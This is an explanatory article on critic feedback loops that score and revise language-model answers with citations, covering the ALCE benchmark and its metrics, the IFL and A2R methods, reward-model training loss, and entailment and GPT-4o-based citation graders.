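# Critic feedback loops for improving cited answers from language models

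## Answers with citations and how they are measured

Critic feedback loops are methods for improving the cited answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. A search component first finds passages relevant to a question. The language model, called the generator, uses them to write an answer in which bracketed numbers cite the passages behind each sentence. A critic then scores the draft on fluency, correctness and citation quality. The scores become written feedback, such as a note that some sentences lack a source, and the generator rewrites the draft with that feedback in its prompt. One pass of scoring, feedback and revision is called a round, and the loop ends after a set number of rounds or once the scores are high enough. Researchers compare the final answers with those of the base model, the same generator answering once without the loop.

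A critic can be a reward model, which researchers train to output a score, or an entailment model, which predicts whether a passage supports a statement. It can also be a simple metric or a second language model with suitable instructions.

### The task and its failures

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined the task in the form that most later work on these loops uses. A system receives a question and a large collection of text divided into 100-word passages. It must return a series of statements, usually one per sentence, each citing at most three supporting passages. Commercial search assistants tend to cite whole web pages, but Gao and colleagues chose short passages because they are easier for people to check and more of them fit into a model's prompt.

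*Towards Reliable and Fluent Large Language Models* (Lee, Whang and colleagues, 2023) uses a question about the population of Seoul to illustrate two kinds of error in cited answers. One retrieved passage gives 9.41 million for Seoul, and another gives 1.44 million for Daejeon. An answer of 9.41 million that cites the Daejeon passage has the right fact and the wrong citation. An answer of 2 million that cites the Seoul passage has an invented fact, and its citation looks correct until a reader checks the passage. The researchers also found answers that left out important information from the passages and answers that included unnecessary material. They classify both as fluency problems, which is a little odd, since the standard fluency metric doesn't directly detect missing facts.

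A flawed answer often contains more than one error. *Ask, Assess, and Refine* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks who was top scorer when Arsenal last won the Premier League. The answer lists Robin van Persie among the players of that 2003–2004 season, although he had not yet joined the club, and cites the wrong passage for Patrick Vieira.

These failures were very common when the research began. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to four commercial systems (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and paid people to check the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

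Newer systems do better, though the measures differ too much for a direct comparison. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven configurations of search-augmented models on identical search results. Unfaithful citations appeared in 6.4% of runs where the model answered from search snippets alone and 2.3% of runs where it opened a page and cited it. They were concentrated in outdated answers. On open questions with sources, 27 of 33 citations were unfaithful when the answer was outdated, compared with 6 of 694 when it was current.

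*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8% of the web addresses cited by eight search-augmented models were invented. For two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, the pooled share was 10.7%, with 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Dead links are at least easy to detect. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models on whether their links work, whether the linked page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim. Models did worst on the last measure, factual accuracy, and also differed most on it. The citation metrics described below also try to measure whether a source supports the claim.

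### Where the loop came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) is the direct predecessor of critic feedback loops for cited answers. It uses one language model in three roles, with a different prompt for each and no training. The model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it with all earlier drafts and comments in its prompt, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code, this raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt.

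They found that specific feedback worked better than vague feedback, though the benefit depended heavily on the task. On a task of reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. The gaps on the other two tasks they tested were much smaller. The method did almost nothing for mathematics, because the model could not find its own mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. That is probably the best early argument for a separate critic, since a model may be able to repair an error that it cannot spot.

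*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, December 2022) had already used critique and revision to make a model's responses less harmful. The researchers asked a model to criticize its own harmful responses using a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and then to revise them. They repeated this several times and fine-tuned a model on the revisions so that it learned the corrections.

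In their experiments, small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference, and many critiques were inaccurate or overstated. One likely reason the critique didn't help large models is that the instruction to revise already named the fault to remove. The finding may not carry over to citations, because a missing citation is a more local problem than a harmful tone, but it is a reason to ask whether the written feedback in a loop improves the revisions.

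Both projects also found trade-offs between aspects of quality. In Constitutional AI, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while pure helpfulness scores fell. When Madaan and colleagues asked a model to invent acronyms, one quality improved between rounds while another declined. They had the model score each quality separately to track these trade-offs.

Cited answers had no agreed list of qualities to score until May 2023, when Gao and colleagues supplied one with their benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). In September 2023, Lee and colleagues introduced iterative feedback learning (IFL), which they said was inspired by Self-Refine and Constitutional AI. They trained a critic to score fluency, correctness and citations, and had ChatGPT revise its answers in response. In March 2024, a team with the same first author introduced its successor, Ask, Assess and Refine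 (A2R), which dropped the trained critic and fed ALCE's metrics for correctness and citations back to the generator.

### ALCE's three datasets

ALCE has nearly become a common standard. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 300 different evaluation metrics. Only two evaluation frameworks, one of them ALCE, appeared in more than one study. ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three older datasets and offers no training data.

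**ASQA** contains ambiguous factual questions, such as "When did the US break away from England?" The declaration of independence in July 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in September 1783 are both defensible answers. The questions and the short answers to each reading come from an earlier dataset, AmbigQA. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) added longer answers, about 65 words on average, in which trained annotators explain how the readings relate. Systems search 21 million passages from Wikipedia.

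**QAMPARI** contains questions that call for a list, such as "Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast?" Each question has at least 5 correct answers, with a mean of 13, and the answers are usually spread over many paragraphs. Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) generated the questions from Wikipedia tables and from Wikidata, a database of linked facts. They then had people reword the test questions in natural language and check that Wikipedia's text supports each answer. ALCE uses the same Wikipedia passages for QAMPARI as for ASQA.

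**ELI5** takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A typical one is "How do student loans affect getting a mortgage?" Reddit users' answers average 130 words, according to *ELI5* (2019). The search collection contains 899 million passages from the web. A correct answer is much harder to define for ELI5 than for ASQA. Stelmakh and colleagues measured the word overlap between pairs of human answers to the same question and got 49.6 for ASQA but 16.9 for ELI5.

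### Fluency and correctness

The fluency metric, MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones. A language model converts every text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups. The share of human texts in each group gives a distribution P, and the share of machine texts gives a distribution Q. MAUVE then measures how far each lies from mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. Q lies far from the mixture when the machine writes things people rarely write, such as endless repetition, and P lies far from it when people write things the machine never produces. MAUVE transforms the distances so that small ones become high values, plots them against each other, and takes the area under the resulting curve as the score. The maximum score is 1, which requires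 identical distributions. Papers on cited answers usually multiply the score by 100.

MAUVE is computed over a collection of texts, so a critic cannot use it to identify what is wrong with a single draft. It is also very sensitive to length and style. Gao and colleagues cut all texts to 100 words because the results on ELI5 were unstable beyond that length. Because most language models write fluently anyway, they use MAUVE mainly as a sanity check that the score is high enough, and give little weight to small differences. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues left it out of the scores that guide A2R's revisions, though they still report it in their results.

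Correctness needs a different metric for each dataset.

- **EM recall** (ASQA) is the share of the known short answers that appear word for word in the response, after some normalization and allowing for listed aliases. If the dataset lists two dates and the response contains one, EM recall is 50%. The check looks only for the string, so a date in a false sentence counts as much as a date in a true one.
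- **Recall-5 and precision** (QAMPARI) compare two lists. Precision is the share of the system's items that are correct. Recall would normally be the share of all correct items that the system found, but Gao and colleagues reasoned that users often want only a few examples, so recall-5 awards 100% for 5 correct items. Suppose a question has 13 answers and a system lists 6 items, 5 of them right. Ordinary recall is 5/13, or 38%, while recall-5 is 100% and precision is 83%.
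- **Claim recall** (ELI5) starts from the human answer. A language model breaks it into three short sub-claims, and an entailment model checks how many of them the response entails. Gao and colleagues read 120 such sub-claims and judged 112 to be relevant and faithful to the original.

Claim recall replaced ROUGE-L, an older measure of word overlap, because ROUGE-L is easy to game. On ELI5, ChatGPT scored 20.6 on ROUGE-L, and pasting in the top search result scored 19.1. Their claim recall scores were 12.0 and 3.0. An accurate response can still score low on claim recall, because three sub-claims from one Reddit user's answer cannot cover every good answer to an open question.

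### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues introduced these two metrics with human judges, and Gao and colleagues automated them using an entailment model called TRUE. The model's output, written φ(passages, statement), is 1 if the passages support the statement and 0 if they do not.

Citation recall is the average score of a response's statements. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, support it, and 0 otherwise.

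Citation precision looks at single citations, and its purpose is to catch irrelevant ones. Take a statement s with a set of cited passages C. A passage c in that set is irrelevant if and only if both of these hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, meaning that c does not support the statement alone; and
- φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that the remaining citations support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a citation recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The response's citation precision is the average score of its citations. The rule deliberately allows redundant citations, since human writers also cite twice for important claims. If two passages each fully support a claim, both citations score 1.

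Liu and colleagues defined citation F1 as the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a system scores well only if both are high.

In an invented example, a user asks about the history of a lighthouse in the town of Varnby, and the generator has five passages. Passage A gives 1871 as the opening year. Passage B names Ida Holm as the designer. Passage C describes a storm that wrecked the lamp room in 1902. Passage D is about the town's fishing fleet. Passage E reports that the town bought the tower in 1990.

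| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Do the cited passages support it? | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida Holm designed the lighthouse, which opened in 1871. | A, B | Yes, together | A and B |
| A storm wrecked the lamp room in 1902. | C, D | Yes | C |
| The tower became a museum in 1990. | E | No | None |

Neither A nor B supports the first sentence alone, but removing either one leaves it unsupported, so neither is irrelevant. D is irrelevant because it does not support the second sentence, and C is enough without it. E is on the right topic and has the right year but does not mention a museum, so the third sentence has a recall of 0 and its citation also scores 0.

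Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/3, or 66.7%. Three of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 60%. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.667 / (0.60 + 0.667), or 63.2%. The unsupported mention of the museum lowers both recall and precision. Deleting the citation to D would raise precision to 75% and F1 to 70.6% without changing the text.

The rule has a known flaw in how it handles partial support. Suppose the first sentence also cited a passage F that, like A, gives only the opening year. The formal rule now counts A as irrelevant, because A does not support the whole sentence alone and B and F together support it without A. F is irrelevant too, because A and B support the sentence without F. Precision for that sentence falls to 1/3, although removing both A and F would leave the year without a source. Liu and colleagues' human judges could mark a citation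 as giving full, partial or no support. Partial support earned credit when the citations together fully supported the statement and none did so alone, so all three citations would have counted. Gao and colleagues knew of the problem but found no model that could recognize partial support reliably, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. They still report that the automatic scores correlate strongly with human judgments.

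### Why one score is not enough

Citation scores are easy to raise by copying retrieved text. Gao and colleagues tested two such cheats on ASQA using citation scores, MAUVE and EM recall, and each cheat failed only one of the three measures. Returning the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, gave a citation recall and precision of 99.4%, compared with 73.6% recall for an ordinary ChatGPT answer. However, MAUVE fell from 66.6 to 20.8 because the passage is much longer than a human answer. Returning only the passage's first two sentences kept MAUVE at 67.2 and the citation scores at 98.7%, but EM recall dropped from 40.4 to 18.9.

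Something similar seems to have happened in commercial products. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. They attribute this to some systems copying or closely paraphrasing the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant to the query.

For anyone building a loop, though, the metrics differ in an important practical way: what they need in order to run.

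| Metric | Dataset | What the response is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | ASQA, ELI5 | A collection of human-written answers |
| EM recall | ASQA | The reference short answers |
| Recall-5 and precision | QAMPARI | The reference list |
| Claim recall | ELI5 | Sub-claims from the reference answer |
| Citation recall and precision | All three | The passages the response cites |

All the correctness metrics require a reference answer, which comes with the dataset and does not exist for a real user's question. The citation metrics require only the response and its cited passages, so a deployed system could compute them for any question. But they don't measure whether a passage is right, so a sentence that accurately repeats an outdated or mistaken source gets a full score.

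IFL's trained critic does not need a reference answer, because it scores a response using the question, the documents and the response itself. A2R's scoring step takes the ground truth as an input, so the correctness feedback in its experiments relies on information that a real deployment would not have. Lee and colleagues suggest that other automatic metrics could be used instead in practice, such as AlignScore and FActScore, which measure factual consistency.

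## Training a critic to score fluency, correctness and citations

A critic must be trained on examples of good and bad answers before it can score new ones. Lee and colleagues had no labelled examples covering fluency, correctness and citations together when they built IFL, so they had ChatGPT write both good and deliberately bad answers to questions from ASQA.

### Good answers and deliberate errors

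To produce the good answers, ChatGPT was given a question with search results and asked for a detailed, correct answer in an unbiased, journalistic tone, with at least one citation per sentence. Bad answers were then produced for each aspect (fluency, correctness and citations).

- **Fluency:** They asked ChatGPT for at least 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) of text that was "not fluent, inconsistent, and not coherent". It had to keep repeating long phrases and mention the same dates, people and organizations at least twice.
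- **Correctness:** They asked for fake answers, as if from a parallel universe, with extra information that the search results do not contain. Wrong numbers, dates and names were fine, and ChatGPT could also use its own knowledge.
- **Citations:** They took existing citations and randomly shuffled or removed them.

In the earlier invented example, Ida Holm designed the lighthouse in Varnby, which opened in 1871. An answer with poor fluency would repeat Holm's name and the year for 150 words. An incorrect answer might say that a sculptor built the lighthouse on a raft in 1790. An answer with poor citations could keep the correct sentence but cite the passages about the storm and the fishing fleet.

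Getting training data this way takes very little work, because the prompt that produces an answer also determines its label. But the labels are accurate only if ChatGPT follows the prompts, and Lee and colleagues don't report that anyone checked them by hand.

The labels on the good answers are probably less reliable than those on the bad ones. When Gao and colleagues measured ordinary ChatGPT answers to ASQA questions, citation recall was 73.6%. If the good answers in IFL's training data were of similar quality, the critic was trained to give high scores to answers in which about a quarter of the sentences lacked full support. ChatGPT is also IFL's generator, so the critic was trained to score the typical output of the model it was meant to correct as good.

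Lee and colleagues also don't report how many examples they made or which ASQA questions they used. Their final experiments use ASQA questions too, so the two sets may overlap.

### Turning a summarizer into a critic

The critic is based on GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters. Lee and colleagues started from a version already trained to summarize Reddit posts. They don't name the exact version, but their description matches one in a public tutorial, Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*.

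Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, explain how to convert such a summarizer into a reward model. They replaced the language model's final layer, which normally gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the model on 92,534 comparisons between summaries. The tutorial's code uses the model's output at the end of the text as the score for the whole text.

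Lee and colleagues used the version of the summarizer from before this last step, so their critic did not learn from those comparisons. It learned to judge cited answers from the ChatGPT data. For each aspect, they trained it on one good answer and three bad ones. They sometimes refer to one critic model and sometimes to several, so it is unclear whether a single network produces all three scores.

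### The loss and what it leaves open

Write R(answer) for the critic's score. Training adjusts the critic to reduce this loss:

L = Σ log(1 + exp(R(bad) − R(good)))

The sum includes every pair of a good and a bad answer. If both answers get the same score, the pair adds log 2, or 0.693, to the sum. If the good answer scores far higher, the exponential is close to 0, so the pair adds almost nothing. If the bad answer scores 3 points higher, the pair adds 3.05.

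This is the standard loss for reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, derive it from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that the first of two answers is better depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(good beats bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(bad) − R(good)))

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. Lee and colleagues report the critic's average scores for good and for bad answers, which are enough to work out the loss for a typical pair.

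| Aspect | Average good score | Average bad score | Gap | Loss for one pair | P(good beats bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −0.35 | −1.36 | 1.01 | 0.311 | 73% |
| Correctness | 1.12 | −1.25 | 2.37 | 0.089 | 91% |
| Citations | 0.93 | −1.75 | 2.68 | 0.066 | 94% |

For fluency, the calculation is log(1 + exp(−1.36 + 0.35)) = log(1 + 0.364) = 0.311. With three bad answers for each good one, the totals are 0.93 for fluency, 0.27 for correctness and 0.20 for citations. A critic that gave every answer the same score would have a total of 2.08. The real average losses are probably somewhat higher, because pairs with unusually small gaps add more to the loss than pairs with unusually large gaps take away.

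The average good answer has a negative fluency score because the loss depends only on the gap between good and bad answers, so training does not push good answers above zero or bad ones below it. Adding 5 to every fluency score would raise the averages to 4.65 and 3.64 but leave the gap at 1.01 and the loss at 0.311. A score of −0.35 is average for a good answer on fluency but closer to the average bad answer on correctness.

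For this reason, developers often shift the scores after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the mean, and the Weights & Biases tutorial shifts scores so that the reference summaries average 0. Lee and colleagues instead clip the scores to between −2 and 2 and use the averages in the table to decide whether an aspect gets positive or negative feedback.

Even when scores are comparable between aspects, they may not be comparable between questions. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same question, so the critic could add 3 points to the score of every answer about sport without changing the loss. A bad answer about sport might then outscore a good answer about law. The loss doesn't prevent this, which matters for any loop that compares scores with a fixed threshold.

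### Why 97% accuracy says little about subtle errors

The critic's accuracy was 97.28% for fluency, 98.46% for correctness and 97.96% for citations. Lee and colleagues conclude that the critic can give reliable feedback, but I think these figures support only the much narrower conclusion that it can recognize the errors they asked for.

They also don't say whether accuracy means picking the better answer of two, where guessing gives 50%, or the best of four, where it gives 25%.

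Most of the errors are easy to detect without judging quality. A word count would catch most of the bad fluency answers, because they have at least 200 tokens while ChatGPT's ordinary answers average 74 words. A check for brackets would catch missing citations. Shuffled citations are a better test, because the text stays the same and the critic has to compare the answer with the passages.

Real citation errors are often subtler than these. Random shuffling would rarely produce an error like the one in the lighthouse museum example, where the cited passage has the right topic and year but lacks the key fact.

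The training signal from the loss also weakens once the critic can separate the easy pairs. The correction from each pair is proportional to 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 at the average fluency gap and 0.06 at the average citation gap. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports that the correction also depends on how far apart the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Two answers that differ by a single date may therefore produce only a small correction even when the critic ranks them wrongly. The paper proposes giving such pairs more weight.

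Harder training examples would help too. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judging the multi-step work of AI agents, includes bad examples made by adding a small fault to a high-scoring one, so that a judge can't tell the two apart by length or formatting. For cited answers, one could change a single year, or replace a citation with one to a passage on the same topic that lacks the key fact.

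However, synthetic errors are not necessarily worse than natural ones. *OS-Oracle* (2025) compared two ways of training critics for agents that operate computer interfaces. Both used 50,000 correct actions. One added 50,000 synthetic errors, and the other added 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. The synthetic errors produced a clearly better critic, while the GPT-4o labels produced one that was worse than the baseline, probably because many of the labels were wrong. So the problem with IFL's data is more likely that the errors are crude than that they are artificial.

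### Critics trained on human labels

Researchers had already trained critics for sourced answers on human judgments. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers a question with a short claim and an exact quote from a web page. Raters compared two answers to the same question. They judged whether each was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (the quote was enough to show that the whole answer was true), then chose the one they preferred.

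The researchers kept only raters whose judgments matched their own at least 85% of the time, and just 24 of the first 100 candidates passed.

GopherCite's reward model had seven billion parameters, about the same as IFL's critic, and trained on 33,242 comparisons, including 5,817 fabricated from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Some of the fabricated pairs contain the same claim twice, once with a real supporting quote and once with random sentences as the quote, much like IFL's shuffled citations. When the researchers rated 50 fabricated comparisons themselves, they agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time. GopherCite used synthetic errors to supplement more than 27,000 human-rated pairs, while IFL relied entirely on synthetic errors.

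The reward model was also trained to predict whether a single answer was both supported and plausible. Unlike a comparison, this label means the same thing for every question.

Menick and colleagues then tested the scores on a set of short factual questions. Human raters found 50.4% of the generator's first answers both supported and plausible. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, this rose to 80.0%. The researchers also had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the score fell below a single threshold used for all questions. More than 90% of its answers were then supported and plausible, while it still attempted 70% of the questions. Scores were evidently comparable enough across questions for a single threshold to work. A pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this, but the second training task may have helped.

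*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is a closer comparison because it also used ASQA questions and scored different kinds of error separately. Wu, Hu and colleagues had a small language model, T5-large, answer the questions from relevant passages and paid people to mark the errors. Labelling each answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, so labelling all 3,353 training and development examples would have cost roughly $5,500.

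They trained a separate critic for each of three kinds of error:

- **Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence**, judged for each part of a sentence. The critic was 69.6% accurate.
- **Incorrect or unverifiable facts**, judged for each sentence against the passages. The critic was 77.8% accurate.
- **Missing information**, judged for the whole answer by comparing pairs. The critic was 70.9% accurate.

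These figures are far below IFL's, although the comparison isn't quite fair. Wu and colleagues used a smaller model, and finding the faulty sentence is harder than telling a good answer from a terrible one. Disagreement between human annotators also limits how well a critic can score. Two annotators agreed on 83% of sentence parts for the first kind of error and 92% of sentences for the second, but the critics still fell about 14 points short of that agreement. For factual errors, 68% of the training sentences had no error, so a critic that always predicted "no error" would not have scored much lower.

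The factual critic often made mistakes on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages. The relevance critic made mistakes on background information that was related to the question but didn't directly answer it. Neither problem is likely to arise with IFL's deliberate errors.

One result does support IFL's choice to score each aspect separately. Wu and colleagues also trained a critic on people's overall preferences between answers, and it was only 57.2% accurate. Scoring one aspect at a time seems to give a critic a clearer task. IFL's critic also has the advantage of training on ChatGPT's writing and then scoring ChatGPT's writing. Wu and colleagues did not use their critics on ChatGPT's answers because they doubted that training on T5's output would transfer.

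Larger reward models have trouble with natural errors too. In *RAG-RewardBench*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested 45 of them on pairs of answers that 24 language models had written from retrieved documents. The best model overall chose the better answer 78.3% of the time, but only 68.1% on the questions used to test citation quality, some of which came from ASQA. Guessing would give 50%. Four commercial models had judged which answer was better, and their citation ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

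### What IFL's critic probably learned

Lee and colleagues did not test what their critic responds to, so the following is inference from the training data.

The fluency critic may have learned to favour short answers. Every bad example was supposed to be long, while the good examples had no length requirement, so the critic could have used length to tell them apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores, which is the opposite bias. IFL's answers shrank from 74 to 63 words after one round, but that may be because the feedback asked for conciseness. Having the critic score a long, well-written answer and a short, repetitive one would help test whether it favours short answers.

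A preference for short answers could do harm on ASQA, where a good answer has to cover several readings of a question. When Wu and colleagues used their critics to train a generator, raising the relevance critic's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 110 words to 75 and lowered its completeness score from 0.241 to −0.231.

 (Wu and colleagues don't give the unit of length, so these may be tokens instead of words.)

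The correctness critic probably learned to check whether an answer is faithful to the passages. The prompt for bad answers allowed ChatGPT to use its own knowledge, so some of the "incorrect" examples may contain true statements that the passages don't mention. Penalizing such statements is reasonable in a system that has to cite its sources, but Lee and colleagues' correctness metric, EM recall, instead measures how well an answer covers the known short answers.

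An answer that gives only 1776 as the year the US broke away from England is faithful to its source but leaves out the treaty of 1783. Nothing in the correctness critic's training data would teach it to lower the score for this omission. The fluency critic wouldn't learn to catch it either, because its bad examples are long and repetitive rather than incomplete.

This gap matters because omissions are common. Annotators found that 75% of the T5 answers lacked information available in the passages. Wu and colleagues also read ChatGPT's answers to the same kind of question and found them mostly concise and factual, but without the extra information needed to clarify an ambiguous question. If that is typical, IFL's critic had no training on one of its generator's main weaknesses. Deleting one of the known answers from a good response would be an easy way to create the missing examples.

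An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be supported and plausible, but only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A critic that only compares an answer with its passages would have no basis for marking that answer down.

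## Other critics and how accurate they are

A feedback loop can work without a specially trained critic. A2R reuses the entailment model behind ALCE's citation metrics, and Self-Refine prompts a general language model to act as the critic. A newer kind of grader identifies edits it would make to an answer's citations before rating the citations.

| Critic | What it reads | What it returns | Does it need a reference answer? |
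|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | One statement and the passages it cites | Supported or not | No for citations, yes for claim recall |
| Prompted language model | Whatever the prompt includes, usually a claim and its source | A label or score, often with a written reason | Not for citations |
| Edit-based grader | The question, all retrieved passages and the whole answer | Suggested edits and a rating for each statement | No |

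All of these critics sometimes flag good citations (false alarms) and accept bad ones (misses). After a false alarm, the generator may delete a correct citation or rewrite a true sentence, so the final answer can be worse than the base model's. A miss leaves in place an error that would have been there without the loop. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a critic tends to make.

### Entailment models

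Gao and colleagues compared the verdicts of TRUE, ALCE's 11-billion-parameter entailment model, with those of human judges. They matched 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. Some of that agreement is luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

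Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. For recall, observed agreement was 85.1%, so chance agreement was about 51%, since (0.851 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.698.

Averages over many answers match human judgments much more closely than individual verdicts do. For ChatGPT's ordinary answers to ASQA questions, citation recall was 74.7% according to people and 75.3% according to TRUE. For Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, the figures were 51.6% and 50.3%. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections mostly cancel out, so the averages are good enough for ranking systems. But a loop gives feedback on individual sentences, and about one in seven of those verdicts would be wrong by human standards. For individual citations, more than one in five would be wrong.

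TRUE cannot detect partial support, which explains some of the errors on precision. On both ASQA and ELI5, people rated the precision of both models' ordinary answers 1 to 2 points higher than TRUE did.

Accuracy also varies a lot between datasets. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on four sets of human support labels from AttributionBench, a benchmark for citation checking. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge on a smaller sample.

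| Dataset | Standard entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.692 | 0.918 |
| LFQA | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.909 | 0.878 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.731 |

The standard entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are, showed nearly the opposite pattern. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, was more consistent across the two datasets.

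One possible reason is the length of the evidence, which averages 103 words in AttributedQA and 321 in LFQA. An entailment model may struggle when the support is spread over many sentences. Ding and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and a second entailment model with different training data scored 0.720 on LFQA. They did not test TRUE, but citation recall joins up to three 100-word passages, which is close to LFQA's average length. I would want to check TRUE on such cases before relying on it in a loop.

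Choosing a critic by its results on other datasets doesn't work well either. When the researchers picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.172 lower than the best available scorer's. Opus 4.8 avoided the collapse on LFQA, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items.

### Grading citations by editing them

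Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that a good citation involves more than support from the cited passage. They built CiteBench, a set of human citation ratings, and CiteEval-Auto, a metric in which GPT-4o follows the same steps as the human raters.

CiteBench's ratings cover 1,200 answers by four language models to questions from ASQA, ELI5 and MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. The raters saw the question, ten retrieved passages and the whole answer. For each statement, they decided where its content came from, proposed edits to its citations and gave a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how well several metrics correlate with these ratings on 1,000 of the answers.

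| Metric | Model | Correlation for statements | Correlation for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE citation recall | T5 (11 billion parameters) | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| ALCE citation F1 | T5 (11 billion parameters) | Not defined | 0.219 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

Unlike ALCE's metrics, CiteEval-Auto reads all the retrieved passages instead of only the cited ones. An entailment model gives full credit to any passage that supports the statement, even if a much better source was available. In one example, a statement about inertia cites the script of a science-fiction film when a physics book would be more credible. ALCE also gives no credit to a citation that supports only part of a statement, even when nothing better exists and the citation helps a reader more than none would.

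CiteEval-Auto also leaves out statements that don't need a citation. In CiteBench, about 13% of statements repeated the user's question, drew a conclusion from earlier sentences or relied on the model's own knowledge. One answer included a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling, based on figures given earlier in the answer. ALCE scores such a sentence 0 if it has no citation, so a loop based on citation recall would push the generator to find a source it doesn't need. GPT-4o was good at identifying these statements (F1 of 0.957), and the correlation with human ratings dropped substantially without this step.

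However, this rule can cause a critic to miss unsupported facts. One answer gave the molecular formula of phenol when the passages mentioned only its molar mass. No retrieved passage could support the formula, so CiteEval's rules exclude the statement from the score. The formula is correct, but an invented fact would also be excluded. If the lighthouse answer added that visitors can climb the tower in summer, and no passage mentioned visitors, the citation rating would not fall. A loop that uses CiteEval-Auto therefore needs a separate check for unsupported facts.

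The ratings themselves are graded instead of yes or no. GPT-4o first lists the edits it would make. It can delete a citation that is misleading, substandard or redundant, or add one that supplies missing evidence, more detail or a more credible source. CiteEval-Auto then combines two ratings. GPT-4o gives one directly, after listing its edits. The other comes from a linear formula:

rating = b + Σ d(a) × (number of edits of type a / total number of edits)

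The researchers fitted the weights d(a) and the constant b to human ratings of 200 other answers. Edits that add a missing citation lower the rating more than edits that delete a superfluous one. When GPT-4o rated citations without listing edits first, its ratings correlated much less with human ratings. The edits can also be given directly to the generator as feedback.

The gap between 0.219 and 0.668 probably overstates how much better this design is. CiteBench's raters followed the same procedure as CiteEval-Auto and were told to consider redundancy and credibility, which ALCE's metrics aren't designed to measure. TRUE can match human judgments 85.1% of the time in one study and correlate so weakly with them in another because the studies asked different questions. Gao and colleagues asked people whether the passages support the sentence, while Xu and colleagues asked how good the citations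 are.

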